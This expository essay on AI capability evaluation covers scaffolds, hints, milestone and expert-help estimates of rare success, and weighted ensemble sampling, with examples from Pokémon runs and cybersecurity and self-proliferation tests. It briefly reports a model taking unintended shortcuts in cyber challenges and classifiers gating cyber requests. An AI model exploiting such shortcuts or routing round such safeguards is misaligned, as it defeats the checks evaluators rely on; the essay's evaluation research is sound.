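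Harding and Sharadin's analysis partly supports this reply. Codex received the same prompt for many multiplications, and its answers changed with the numbers. By their test, it was trying to multiply, and if it succeeded reliably, it could multiply under those conditions. So on their analysis, a model can show an ability when its prompt contains a method, but not when the prompt contains the answer.

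The reply therefore refutes the extreme version of the second view, which credits an aided success entirely to the helper, but it doesn't show that the model could have succeeded alone. A formula sheet still leaves a student to decide which formula applies, whereas a hint that names the faulty program makes the important decision for the agent. "It can do this with that help" does describe an ability, but evaluators shouldn't shorten it to "it can do this".

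### Where revealing becomes teaching

The perturbation test can show that Codex was multiplying after it read the prompt, but not whether it could have done so before. Two papers from 2026 try to determine whether further training brings out an ability the model already had or adds a new one. Researchers can measure more with further training than with a prompt.

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define the line by what a model can practically produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Training that makes such behaviour more likely is elicitation, and training that brings new behaviour within reach is creation. They show that a common form of reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its original behaviour, has roughly this effect:

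new odds of success = old odds × e^(A/β)

Here A is how much more reward a success earns than a failure, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original behaviour. Odds that start at zero stay at zero. But an agent that succeeds 2% of the time needs only a 49-fold increase in its odds to succeed half the time, which happens when A/β is about 3.9. A large improvement in a score can therefore come from behaviour the model already had.

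In practice the old odds are almost never exactly zero, because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of words. The line then depends on how many attempts the evaluator can make. If a model does something once in a million attempts, an evaluator almost certainly won't see it in a hundred attempts, but has a 63% chance of seeing it in a million. Li and Liu accept this, and say that what counts as within reach depends on the model, how it produces answers, how the evaluator judges them, and the computing budget.

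Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much a model learns from its training examples. They point out that an ability a model has but doesn't show can look the same as one it lacks, so a low score before training doesn't show which is the case. Their measure uses surprisal, which is higher when the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. A probability of one in eight, for example, is a surprisal of 3 bits. They take the surprisal on each training example just before the model learns from it, subtract the trained model's average surprisal on new examples, and add up the differences.

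Suppose two models both start at 3 bits per answer and finish at 0.5 bits, which is a probability of about 71%. The first makes the whole improvement after 5 examples, and the second only after 400. The totals are 5 × 2.5 = 12.5 bits and 400 × 2.5 = 1,000 bits. The first model probably had most of the ability already, and the training taught the second one much more. But the total can be any size, and this arithmetic doesn't give a threshold between revealing an ability and teaching it. Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, so fast learning doesn't prove that the ability was already there.

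The idea carries over loosely to prompts. "Let's think step by step" contains no information about any particular problem, so a model that succeeds with it could probably already do the task. A prompt that sets out a full method for multiplication contains much of what the task requires. But the amount of information can be a misleading measure of help, because a short hint may save a lot of work. Identifying one program out of a hundred takes fewer than seven bits, yet finding the right one may have been the hardest part of the attack.

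## The view that a score belongs to a model and its conditions together

People who hold a third view think every score describes a model and its conditions together, so "what can the model do?" has no answer until someone specifies the conditions. They deny that there must be some fact about what the model can do without help, which seems true whether help reveals an ability or does part of the work.

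### Why there is no score for the model alone

A language model is, at its core, a mathematical function that takes a list of tokens (words or parts of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Harding and Sharadin explain that neither the input nor the output of this function is text. Developers have to add a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, and a procedure for choosing a token from the scores, and for an agent they also have to add a scaffold.

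The core function can't type a command on its own, so it has no success rate on the three-step task. Even the unaided score of 1.44% is for a model with a command line, some way of storing earlier messages, and a time limit. An evaluator can change any of these conditions, but can't remove them all and still run the test.

Zhu and colleagues apply this argument to comparisons between agents. If two models get different scores, one may be better at the task, but the scaffold may suit it better, or the test environment may have changed between runs. One provider's content filter may block a prompt that another provider allows. The standing instructions in one scaffold are about 200 words long, while those in another are about 2,000 and include worked examples and a planning procedure. On a long task, a model may fail if its scaffold deletes the oldest messages when space runs out, but succeed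 if it can search them. A test on the live web can give a different result a few months later because the pages with the answers have changed or disappeared.

Nobody would call any of these a hint. Choosing the simplest scaffold doesn't avoid the problem either. Deleting old messages is simpler than making them searchable, but the resulting score is no closer to a score for the model alone.

### Where the model ends

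Evaluators still need to decide what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin count only the core function and treat everything around it as background conditions. They also give a rule for drawing the line elsewhere. If evaluators keep a feature the same in every test of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If every test of the three-step agent uses the same browser, the browser could count as part of the agent, but the administrator's rights could not, because the evaluator supplies them only in some runs.

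Harding and Sharadin think it is appropriate to say that a scaffold has created a new model when it becomes very complex, for example by chaining many calls to a language model. On this reading, a team of ten agents that check one another's attacks is a different system, rather than the original agent with some help, so its score belongs to the team.

Harding and Sharadin accept that the boundary is largely a convention. Oddly, their rule means the boundary can move because one evaluator tries a different browser, even if the model hasn't changed. The rule also doesn't determine who deserves the credit for a success. If evaluators gave the agent administrator's rights in every test, the rights would count as part of the system, and 72% would be an accurate score for that system, but the evaluator would still be doing the second step.

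### General and deployment-specific abilities

Harding and Sharadin also separate a general ability from the ability to do something in a particular deployment. They borrow an example from philosophy, in which someone who can break a vase keeps that general ability even while thick bubble wrap around the vase stops them from using it. Similarly, a perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from giving users harmful instructions, although the model behind the filter could still write them.

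Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) describes a similar real case, in which two products use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, which is open to the public, separate AI classifiers detect requests related to cybersecurity and pass them to an older model. Anthropic lifted those safeguards in Mythos 5 for a small group of approved organisations. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on cyberattack tasks, with blocking switched on and nobody trying to evade it, the model made no progress. Mythos 5 shows that the underlying model has the ability, but Fable 5's ordinary users could not reach it. Someone assessing the public product needs to know what the model can do with the safeguards on, while someone worried that a thief might steal the model needs to know what it can do without them.

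A model can also have an ability in a specific deployment without having it in general. Suppose Kevin can't tell Ming vases from forgeries, but remembers which are which among the vases he has already seen. He would do well at an auction house that sold only those vases. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a fixed set of customer questions may be reliable until someone asks a new one.

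### Claude and Gemini play Pokémon

Two public experiments in 2025 showed how hard it is to separate a model from its scaffold. David Hershey, who works at Anthropic, streamed Claude playing *Pokémon Red*, and Joel Z, a software engineer with no connection to Google, streamed Gemini playing *Pokémon Blue*. These are nearly identical games from the 1990s in which the player explores towns and caves, solves puzzles and fights with captured creatures.

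By April 2025 Gemini had got nearly twice as far as Claude, in about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. But as Bradshaw (2025) argued in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, this did not show that Gemini was the better player. Both scaffolds supplied annotated screenshots, data from the game's memory, somewhere to keep notes, and a second copy of the model to criticise the first. They differed in other ways:

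| | Claude's scaffold | Gemini's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Screen | Screenshots with a grid of coordinates | Screenshots with more detailed text labels |
| Map | No minimap | A text map that filled in as Gemini explored |
| Finding a route | A tool that walked to any reachable spot on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that planned routes by reasoning |
| Changes by the developer | Mostly before the stream began | During the first run |

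Neither model could read the game's screen well, so Bradshaw considered Gemini's labels and map a significant advantage. Claude arguably had the better tool for finding routes. Joel Z attributed Gemini's lead to his scaffold, and on his page *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025) he asked viewers not to treat the stream as a benchmark. Luck also affected the results, as when Gemini once failed a difficult section because its bag was too full to accept an item it needed. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous comparison would take at least ten full games and perhaps a year, by which time there would be new models to test.

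Gemini finished *Blue* in May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Red* a year later. According to *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026), Hershey had by then added tools for zooming in on the screen and saving screenshots, but had also removed the second copy of Claude and some visual hints. Nobody reran the older models in the new scaffold, so we don't know how much the changes helped. One good reason to credit the model is that Opus 4.7 could see the switches in boulder puzzles without zooming in. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had spent months stuck on these puzzles, which involve pushing boulders onto switches, apparently because it couldn't recognise the switches.

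Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, tried to make such comparisons fairer. They complained that the public runs had mixed up the model and the scaffold, so they tested several models in the same scaffold on the opening part of another game, *Pokémon Emerald*. All five models they describe reached the end of the route. Without a scaffold, leading models made essentially no progress, and in scaffolds built for programming they lost track of where they were in the game. Whether a model could be said to play Pokémon would therefore have depended on the scaffold.

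Karten and colleagues concluded that models needed a scaffold with memory, planning and other aids to make any progress. That was a fair description of the models they tested, but it was soon outdated. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed* using only screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids.

### How general advice has to be

Joel Z allowed himself to improve Gemini's general reasoning but not to give it a walkthrough or instructions for a particular place. He admitted making one exception, telling Gemini to talk to a certain character twice to get a key because a bug in the game made this necessary.

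METR's rule that a repair should work for almost every other kind of task suggests a similar test for advice, which is whether it would also help in a different game. "Your notes may be wrong, so check them against the screen" would help in almost any game, while "Talk to this character twice" would help in only one. Gemini's scaffold also included a copy of the model with special instructions for boulder puzzles. Gemini still had to work out where to push each boulder, but a person had identified the kind of problem and how to approach it.

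Even a tool as general as a minimap, which would help in hundreds of games, does some of the remembering for the model. Joel Z defended it by arguing that people build mental maps as they play and that language models could not yet do so by themselves. That is a good reason to supply a map when testing how well the model plans and fights, but if the evaluator wants to measure whether the model can keep track of where it has been, the map does part of that task. A tool that stores the model's own observations is a milder form of help. In *Research Notes* (2025), the developer of another Pokémon scaffold describes letting models label places on the map. The scaffold stored the labels, but the models had to decide what to write.

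Taking tools away doesn't remove every kind of help either, because the models know about the game from training. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a blogger's attempt, after Anthropic's announcement, with a very simple scaffold. Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight badges in 1,785 turns. The blogger had told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, but its notes included where to collect a parcel, and from whom, 141 turns before the game gave it the parcel to deliver. This was one run of the early game, but it suggests that "from vision alone" describes the scaffold better than how the model played. An unfamiliar game would be a different condition and might give a different score.

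### What a person can do with a model

Outside a test, the surrounding system often includes a person. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malicious software with help from a model that can't create it alone. Conversely, a model may be able to do something its user doesn't know how to ask for.

An aided score can't replace a study of real users. The 72% success rate in the three-step task depends on a helper who supplies the second step every time. If a programmer supplies it only half the time and leaves the other steps to the agent, the success rate is 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.80, or 36%. Real users may also help with the other steps, or reject a good suggestion because they don't recognise that it's good.

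Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose testing three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. From these they calculate two ratios:

Uplift = score of people with AI / score of people alone

Synergy = score of people with AI / the better of the two scores achieved separately

Here are some invented results for the three-step task:

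| User | Person alone | Agent alone | Person with agent | Uplift | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.5% | 1.44% | 5% | 10 | 3.5 |
| Good programmer | 30% | 1.44% | 60% | 2 | 2 |

The agent is the same in both rows, but its effect depends on who uses it. The ratios need to appear beside the raw scores, because the beginner's uplift is five times the programmer's even though the beginner gains only 4.5 percentage points and the programmer gains 30. If a person scores zero alone and succeeds with the model, the uplift is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability.

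Testing the AI alone shows what the person contributes. Suppose a stronger agent succeeds 70% of the time, both alone and when a beginner uses it. The uplift would be 140, but the synergy would be 1, because the beginner is only passing on the agent's work. Models improve quickly enough to change this balance within a year. Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026) reposts Anthropic's report that Opus 4.7 alone programmed a robot dog about 20 times faster than the previous year's best human team using Opus 4.1. This suggests that a study of users with one model may be a poor guide to how users would do with its successor. It doesn't show that the people were slowing the work down, because the models differ.

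### What carries over to a new scaffold

One objection is that if every score belongs to a model and its conditions together, a score is useless once the conditions change. A company that replaced its scaffold would have to test again from scratch, and nobody could say that one model was better than another.

But a measurement can depend on conditions and still be about the thing measured. Water boils at 100°C at sea level and at about 93°C at 2,000 metres. Both figures are facts about water, though neither is the real boiling point, and anyone who knows how boiling depends on air pressure can predict the figure at another altitude. Harding and Sharadin can give a similar reply about models. They identify a model with its core function, so on their view the same model is present in every scaffold and keeps its general abilities when a developer adds a filter or replaces a tool.

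Zhu and colleagues reply that evaluators can compare models by running them all in the same scaffold. They liken this to a wind tunnel, which lets engineers compare two wings in the same air even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. They wouldn't use a commercial product such as Claude Code as the common scaffold, because a competitor's model would then be using tools that Anthropic designed for Claude. They also treat which model contributes more in a fixed scaffold and which finished product works best as separate questions.

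Harding and Sharadin disagree with Zhu and colleagues about what makes a comparison fair. Because identical conditions can hold one model back more than another, Harding and Sharadin would look for the conditions in which each model does best, provided that it is still attempting the task. If someone had run Gemini and Claude in Hershey's scaffold, the comparison would have had the fixed scaffold that Zhu and colleagues wanted, but not a neutral one. Harding and Sharadin would have wanted each model to have the screen labels and tools that suited it. A developer choosing a model for an existing scaffold needs the comparison in that scaffold, while a government that wants to know what a model could do when skilled people use it needs the best result for each model.

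The comparison with water is also limited because physicists know how boiling depends on pressure, while evaluators usually have scores from only a few scaffolds. Results sometimes carry over between scaffolds, and METR found similar time horizons with its general scaffolds and two commercial ones. But Karten and colleagues' models finished the route in a Pokémon scaffold and got lost in scaffolds built for programming. By early 2026 Gemini had finished the game without the minimap and the special helpers, although it could still write its own programs for finding routes. Its 2025 win had shown that Gemini 2.5 Pro could finish the game with Joel Z's tools, but not whether that model could have done so without them.

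## Whether success rates with help can predict success without it

If help only moves a model past an obstacle, an evaluator should be able to use aided runs to calculate how often the model would succeed alone. Researchers have tested this on tasks that models sometimes complete without help, so they could compare the calculated rate with the observed one.

Evaluators mostly want such a calculation when success is rare. An agent that completes a dangerous task once in ten thousand runs will probably fail in all of the first thousand, and each run can take hours. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed methods for this problem in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*. Google DeepMind (2024) presented them as ways to judge how close a model is to succeeding at a task it currently fails that could one day form part of an early warning system.

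### Four ways to estimate a rare success

Evaluators use the methods in order, moving to the next only when the previous one produces no successes. They first run the whole task many times and count the successes, so three successes in a hundred runs give an estimate of 3%.

If every run fails, they divide the task into milestones, which are subtasks that they assume the agent must complete in a fixed order. They start the agent at the beginning of each milestone, as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measure how often it completes that one. Phuong and colleagues set up these starting points from solutions written by people. The estimate for the whole task is the product of the rates:

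P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Here P(M₂ | M₁) is the chance that the agent completes the second milestone once the first is complete. The 1.44% for the three-step task came from the same multiplication. The evaluator supplies finished steps, as in an aided score, but doesn't credit the agent with them, because the product still includes the agent's own success rate at each supplied step.

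If the agent never completes some milestone, an expert helps with it. Each time the agent has to act, the model writes several possible actions, and the evaluator sorts them so that those the model considers most likely come first. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that seems to make progress. The further down the list it is, the more help the expert has given:

cost of choosing attempt i = log₂(i(i + 1)) bits

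Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, trace this formula to information theory. The cost is the surprisal of the expert's choice, which is −log₂ p bits for a choice that had probability p. To use this, an evaluator has to assume in advance how likely the expert is to stop at each place in the list. Phuong and colleagues assumed 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first attempt, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. These probabilities add up to 1, as they should, because each equals 1/i − 1/(i + 1) and almost everything in the sum cancels:

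(1 − 1/2) + (1/2 − 1/3) + (1/3 − 1/4) + … = 1

Choosing the first attempt therefore costs log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The second costs 2.6 bits and the sixteenth 8.1. If the assumed probability had halved at every place instead, the sixteenth would have cost 16 bits. The evaluator adds up the bits for all the steps and converts the total back into a probability:

P(task) = 2^(−total bits)

If the agent fails even with the expert's help, the evaluator calculates the probability that the model would reproduce a human-written solution token for token, including the reasoning. This gives a lower limit on the model's success rate, which may be far below the true rate because it counts only one of the many ways to solve the task. A model that gives a probability of 90% to each of 200 tokens has about a one in 1.4 billion chance of writing that exact solution, although it might easily solve the task in other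 words.

In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a Google DeepMind researcher explains that the methods together show how many bits of assistance a model needs. The hope was that this number would change fairly smoothly as models improved, so that evaluators could plot it over time and predict when a model would pass. For this purpose, the number only has to fall steadily as models get closer to success, even if it isn't an accurate probability.

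### Why milestones need fewer runs

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent completes each of them 5% of the time, so that it completes the whole task 0.25% of the time. An evaluator can afford a hundred runs of the whole task. For about the same computing cost, the evaluator could instead run each half a hundred times. The variance, which measures how much an estimate would vary if the evaluator repeated the experiment, is:

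Whole task: 0.0025 × 0.9975 / 100 ≈ 0.0000249

Milestones: (0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95 / 100)² − 0.05⁴ ≈ 0.0000026

The milestones reduce the variance by a factor of about 9.6, and a simulation by Højmark's group gave 9.5. A hundred runs of the whole task have a 78% chance of producing no successes, while the milestone method has about a 1% chance of giving an estimate of zero. As in the three-step task, few runs of the whole task reach the later part, in this case about five in a hundred.

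Højmark and colleagues also prove that splitting a task into milestones never increases the variance, provided the task consists of those steps in that order.

Milestones can also show where an agent fails. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents for computer security, describes a test in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing a result from earlier in the task. In most of the failed runs, it had never achieved that result, so it had nothing to reuse. The whole-task score was correct but misleading about the skill the researchers were studying.

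### A test on ten tasks

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method and the expert method on ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo could sometimes complete. The tasks involved running code, finding files and solving puzzles. The researchers chose tasks in which each step used the result of the previous one, which should have suited the milestone method.

They ran each whole task and each milestone a hundred times. Unlike Phuong and colleagues, they normally started each milestone from a random one of the agent's own successful runs at the previous milestone. For the expert method, they made three runs per task, with sixteen possible actions at every step.

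They then graded the whole-task runs in two ways. Under the strict rule, a run succeeded only if the agent submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order. Under the ordinary rule, only the final answer counted. Here are three of the ten tasks, with the upper end of the 97.5% interval for the milestone estimate in brackets:

| Task | Success, final answer only | Success, every milestone | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
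|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 3% | 1% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
| Solve puzzles in a series of folders | 79% | 46% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Keep doubling a number | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

Under the strict rule, the real success rate fell outside the milestone method's interval on only one task, the one about changing a program. That miss may have been chance, since the real rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. An agent with a true rate of 0.3%, the top of the interval, would succeed at least once in 100 runs about a quarter of the time.

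When only the final answer counted, the real rate was above the interval on seven of the ten tasks. On two of these, it was only slightly above. The agent completed one of them 76% of the time, when the top of the interval was 75.3%, and that difference is too small to detect with a hundred runs. But the real rate was higher than the milestone estimate on all ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be luck.

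The milestone estimates still ranked the ten tasks by difficulty in almost the same order as the real success rates did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean identical orders. The expert method's estimates had almost no relation to how often the agent succeeded, with a correlation of 0.06. Its highest estimate was 13.8%, for a task that GPT-4o completed 76% of the time. It also put the agent's chance of completing the doubling task at half that of the program task, although the agent completed the doubling task 32 times as often.

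These results come from old models and from tasks with success rates mostly between 25% and 96%. Evaluators most need these methods when success rates are far below 1%, where checking a prediction would take thousands of runs. A method that is wrong on easy tasks is unlikely to become accurate on hard ones, but its errors could be much larger or smaller.

### Other routes to the goal

The milestone estimates are low mainly because agents can reach the goal by other routes. In the folder task, 79 of the hundred runs gave the correct final answer, but only 46 completed every milestone. The other 33 successful runs reached the answer without completing every milestone, which the milestone method treats as impossible.

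Højmark and colleagues chose unusually sequential tasks and expect the problem to be worse on other tasks. Someone repairing a large program can often fix the faults in any order, and someone building a website can choose among many programming tools. A milestone estimate covers only the order and tools the evaluator had in mind. Installing a Bitcoin wallet, one of Phuong and colleagues' tasks, suits the method better because there are few sensible ways to do it.

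A more recent benchmark shows how often a capable agent succeeds despite failing at the parts. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging-101*, collected 57 tasks in which an agent has to turn scientific measurements into an image, such as a medical scan or a picture of a black hole. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 on the plan alone, on the separate functions of the program with an expert's plan supplied, and on the whole task with neither. Its success on the whole task varied with its results on the parts:

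| | Plan correct | Plan incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Every function correct | 5 of 7 tasks | 1 of 6 |
| At least one function incorrect | 8 of 22 | 3 of 22 |

Claude completed 17 whole tasks, and in 11 of them it had failed at least one function test. An evaluator who treated every function as a necessary milestone would have expected it to fail all 11. The function tests often required Claude's results to match the expert program's numbers almost exactly, while the final image only had to be about 90% as good as the expert's. In the whole-task test, Claude could also run its program and correct it up to five times, so an error message could lead it to fix a function it had written wrongly. In the black hole task, its plan left out an important part of the standard method, but the black hole in the test data changed slowly enough for a simpler method to work.

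Claude did best on tasks where it got both the plan and the functions right, so they still mattered. They were useful as a rough indication of difficulty, as in Højmark and colleagues' test, but not as steps the agent had to pass.

### When the parts are easier than the whole

Predictions can also be too high. Claude got the plan and every function right in seven tasks, but failed two of those tasks as a whole. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of fitting the parts together, such as keeping names and data formats consistent across several files. None of the separate tests required this.

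Length alone may also lower success rates. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took difficult science questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three, then put several unrelated ones into a single prompt. Every model did worse, and Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points with ten questions. The paper suggests that models divide their reasoning badly among the questions. Part of the loss could also come from the selection, because a question that a model answers correctly only 90% of the time still has a 73% chance of being selected. Still, an evaluator who tests each step in a fresh session should expect somewhat better results than the agent would get at the same step late in a long task.

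The estimate also depends on the starting point that the evaluator supplies. In the program task, GPT-3.5 Turbo completed the first milestone in only seven of a hundred runs, and its solutions were poor. The estimate for the whole task was 0.1% when the second milestone started from those solutions and 4.3% when it started from a solution written by a person. The agent must therefore have completed the second milestone about 1% of the time from its own work and about 60% of the time from the person's. The real rate under the strict rule was about 1%, between the two estimates.

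This directly tests the assumption that help with one step leaves the others unchanged, and here the assumption was badly wrong. A clean starting point saves the agent a step, but it may also give the agent a tidier program or a better idea to continue from. Starting from the agent's own successful runs avoids this problem, but it requires some successes, and if there are only seven, the estimate depends heavily on the details of those seven runs.

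### Why bits of help don't convert into a success rate

The expert method has a different problem: it counts at least one bit for every step, however easy. The doubling task shows this most clearly. The agent has to submit a number, double it, submit the result and so on, eight times in all. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly ever gets this wrong, so the expert can accept the first attempt at every step. Eight steps at one bit each give the table's estimate of 2⁻⁸, or 0.4%, but the real success rate was 96%.

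Højmark and colleagues use the same point to argue that no formula could convert bits into an accurate success rate. Their argument compares an easy task that needs few bits with a hard one that needs many. If trivial steps, such as printing "hello world", are added to the end of the easy task, each adds a bit but hardly changes the chance of success. After enough of them, the two tasks need the same number of bits, though the agent still nearly always completes the easy one and nearly always fails the hard one. The argument applies to any method that adds bits for trivial steps. An evaluator could add fewer bits for each step by assuming a higher probability for the first attempt, and the researchers accept that this would help a little.

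They also explain the error through importance sampling, a standard method in statistics for studying rare events by making them more common. After making an event more common, the researcher multiplies each result by a correction:

correction = probability without the change / probability with the change

If nearly every action the model writes would make progress, the expert's choice makes almost no difference, so the correction should be close to 1, but Phuong and colleagues' formula never gives more than 1/2.

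The formula is better at hard steps, but only on average. Suppose each attempt has a 2% chance of being useful and the attempts come in random order. Over a very large number of runs, the estimate, 1/(i(i + 1)), averages about 1.9%. But in half of the runs the expert has to read at least 35 attempts, and stopping at the 35th gives an estimate of 0.08%. The average depends on the few runs in which one of the first attempts is useful. With only three runs, as in Højmark and colleagues' test, the estimate will usually be much too low.

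Bits may still be useful for comparing models on the same tasks, because the charge for trivial steps is then similar for each model. Riviere, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma 2*, used Phuong and colleagues' methods on ten tasks related to self-proliferation, meaning an agent's ability to set up copies of itself and acquire the resources to keep them running. No model completed a whole task:

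| Model | Whole tasks completed | Milestones completed | Bits of help for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 0 of 10 | 16 of 45 | 13,026 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0 of 10 | 22 of 45 | 12,462 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0 of 10 | 25 of 45 | 11,046 |

The milestones and the bits ranked the models in the same order, although the whole-task scores were identical. That is roughly what Google DeepMind wanted from an early warning system. But the 11,046 bits are meaningless as a forecast, because converting them into a probability would give Gemini 1.5 Pro a chance of completing all ten tasks that has more than 3,300 zeros after the decimal point. Three models are also too few to show how far the number of bits must fall before a model starts completing tasks alone.

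### A replacement for the expert method

Højmark's group also tried a replacement, the Expert Completion Ratio. The model again writes several actions at each step, but the expert now counts how many of them would make progress, then picks the best one to continue from. If eight out of ten would make progress, the step has a success rate of 80%. The evaluator multiplies the rates for all the steps, as with milestones, so a trivial step with a rate near 100% barely lowers the product.

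On the same ten tasks, the new estimates were much closer to the real success rates than the old ones. The estimate for the doubling task rose from 0.4% to 98.4%, and the rank correlation between estimated and real success rates rose from 0.06 to 0.77. But the estimates were still too low on most tasks. For a calculation about quantities of freon, the new method estimated a success rate of 23.9%, while the agent got the right answer 91% of the time.

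The researchers described some of the method's assumptions as questionable, and they had tried it mainly on tasks with fairly high success rates. The product is accurate only if the expert recognises progress when it happens and every step without progress ruins the run. Progress is difficult to recognise when an approach looks promising but leads nowhere. Real agents often make a useless move and then recover, so counting every such move as a failure makes the estimate too low. Because the expert always continues from the best action, later steps may be easier than they would have been for the agent alone, which would make the estimate too high. These errors could partly cancel on one task and add up on another. The group's paper doesn't include the method, and recommends that evaluators adapt established techniques for estimating rare events.

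### What forty failures can rule out

Evaluators often use milestones to show that success is very unlikely, so they need an upper limit on its probability more than a best estimate. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) examines an example from Phuong and colleagues. Two early Gemini models tried to reproduce a research paper, a task with four milestones, and each model failed all ten runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% probability that a model's chance of completing the whole task in one run was below one in 2,700.

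By the same kind of calculation, forty failures at the whole task would have shown only that the chance of success was below about 9%. The limit from the milestones is more than two hundred times lower because it assumes that the agent has to pass all four, one after another, and that the chances multiply. If there is another route to the goal, most of this apparent precision disappears.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also point out that the limit applies to a single run, while a real attacker can keep trying. The risk then depends on what a failure erases. Let p be the small chance of passing any one milestone, k the number of milestones, and B the total number of attempts at individual milestones. The chance of eventually finishing is roughly:

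If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning: B × pᵏ

If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed: (B × p)ᵏ / k!

With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the chance of success if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but multiplies it by sixteen if the agent keeps its progress. Based on the same forty failures, keeping that chance below 1%, at a confidence level of 97.5%, would allow 185 attempts in the first case but only ten in the second. An intruder whose mistakes trigger an alarm may have to start again, but someone writing software can save each finished part, so the lower figure seems more appropriate for reproducing a research paper.

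Even these figures depend on the agent never being more likely to pass a milestone in real use than from the evaluator's prepared starting point, whatever has happened earlier. The tests can't check this assumption, and an agent that learns from its failures would break it.

Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can also give the wrong overall rate when a hidden cause affects several steps at once. Suppose two steps of an attack both work only against an old version of some software, which one computer in ten still uses. An evaluator who tests each step on a fresh computer will measure 10% for both and multiply them to get 1%. But an attacker who passes the first step has found a computer with the old version, so the second step will work too, and the real rate is 10%. The evaluator could discover this by starting the second step from the agent's own successful runs instead of from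 a prepared starting point.

### Estimating rare success without helping

In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Google DeepMind ran each cybersecurity challenge between 10 and 200 times and counted it as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges that each tested a single skill, such as writing an attack for a known flaw, but none of 13 newer challenges that required a whole attack with several stages.

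The two sets contained different challenges, so this isn't a strict test of whether success on the parts predicts success on the whole. It does show why a count of solved parts is a poor predictor. A model can be credited with a skill after succeeding once in a hundred attempts. If an attack needed four skills at that rate, the model would complete it about once in a hundred million attempts. The score of zero also doesn't rule out some ability. If a model fails all of ten attempts at a challenge, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 200 failures, the limit is about 1.5%.

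In two of the 11 solved challenges, Gemini found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Experts examined the records, judged that the shortcuts had made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both as solved. An evaluator's list of milestones would also have missed these routes.

Weighted ensemble sampling, one of the techniques Højmark and colleagues recommended, estimates a low success rate without giving the model any of the steps. The evaluator starts many runs, pauses them at intervals, and makes extra copies of the most promising ones. Each run carries a weight so the copies don't distort the result. Suppose five runs out of a hundred have found a way into a network. Together they represent 5% of the total weight. The evaluator might replace them with 50 copies that carry 0.1% each, and cut the other 95 runs down to 50 that carry 1.9% each. If five of the promising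 copies succeed and none of the other runs do, the estimate is 5 × 0.1%, or 0.5%.

The method shares the main advantage of milestones, since most of the effort no longer goes into runs that fail early. But the model does all the work in the successful runs itself, and the evaluator keeps some unpromising runs in case they succeed by another route. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) prove in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that the estimate is correct on average however the evaluator groups the runs, so misjudging which runs are promising wastes effort but doesn't bias the estimate.

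Their experiments suggest that the waste can be considerable. In one, they estimated how often a tiny language model would continue a children's story with toxic text, which happened about once in 80,000 stories. The best method grouped the unfinished stories by the model's internal activity at first and by a toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still. The rate used for comparison came from only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so the experiment can't show precisely how accurate the estimates were.

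*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise applies methods from physics to rare outputs, and names direct sampling as the only directly comparable method for its setting. Liu and colleagues also tested larger models, but only on single responses to harmful requests. To use weighted ensembles on an agent, an evaluator would have to copy the agent's memory and its whole computer environment each time a run split, which is practical for a simulated network but not for the live internet. The evaluator would also need a way to recognise a promising run before it succeeded.

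## What cybersecurity tests with supplied subtasks have shown

Starting an agent partway through a task gives it finished work. Cybersecurity researchers have also tried a seemingly milder form of help, asking the agent a series of questions that lead towards the answer. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) did this with 40 puzzles from professional hacking competitions.

### Three scores for the same puzzles

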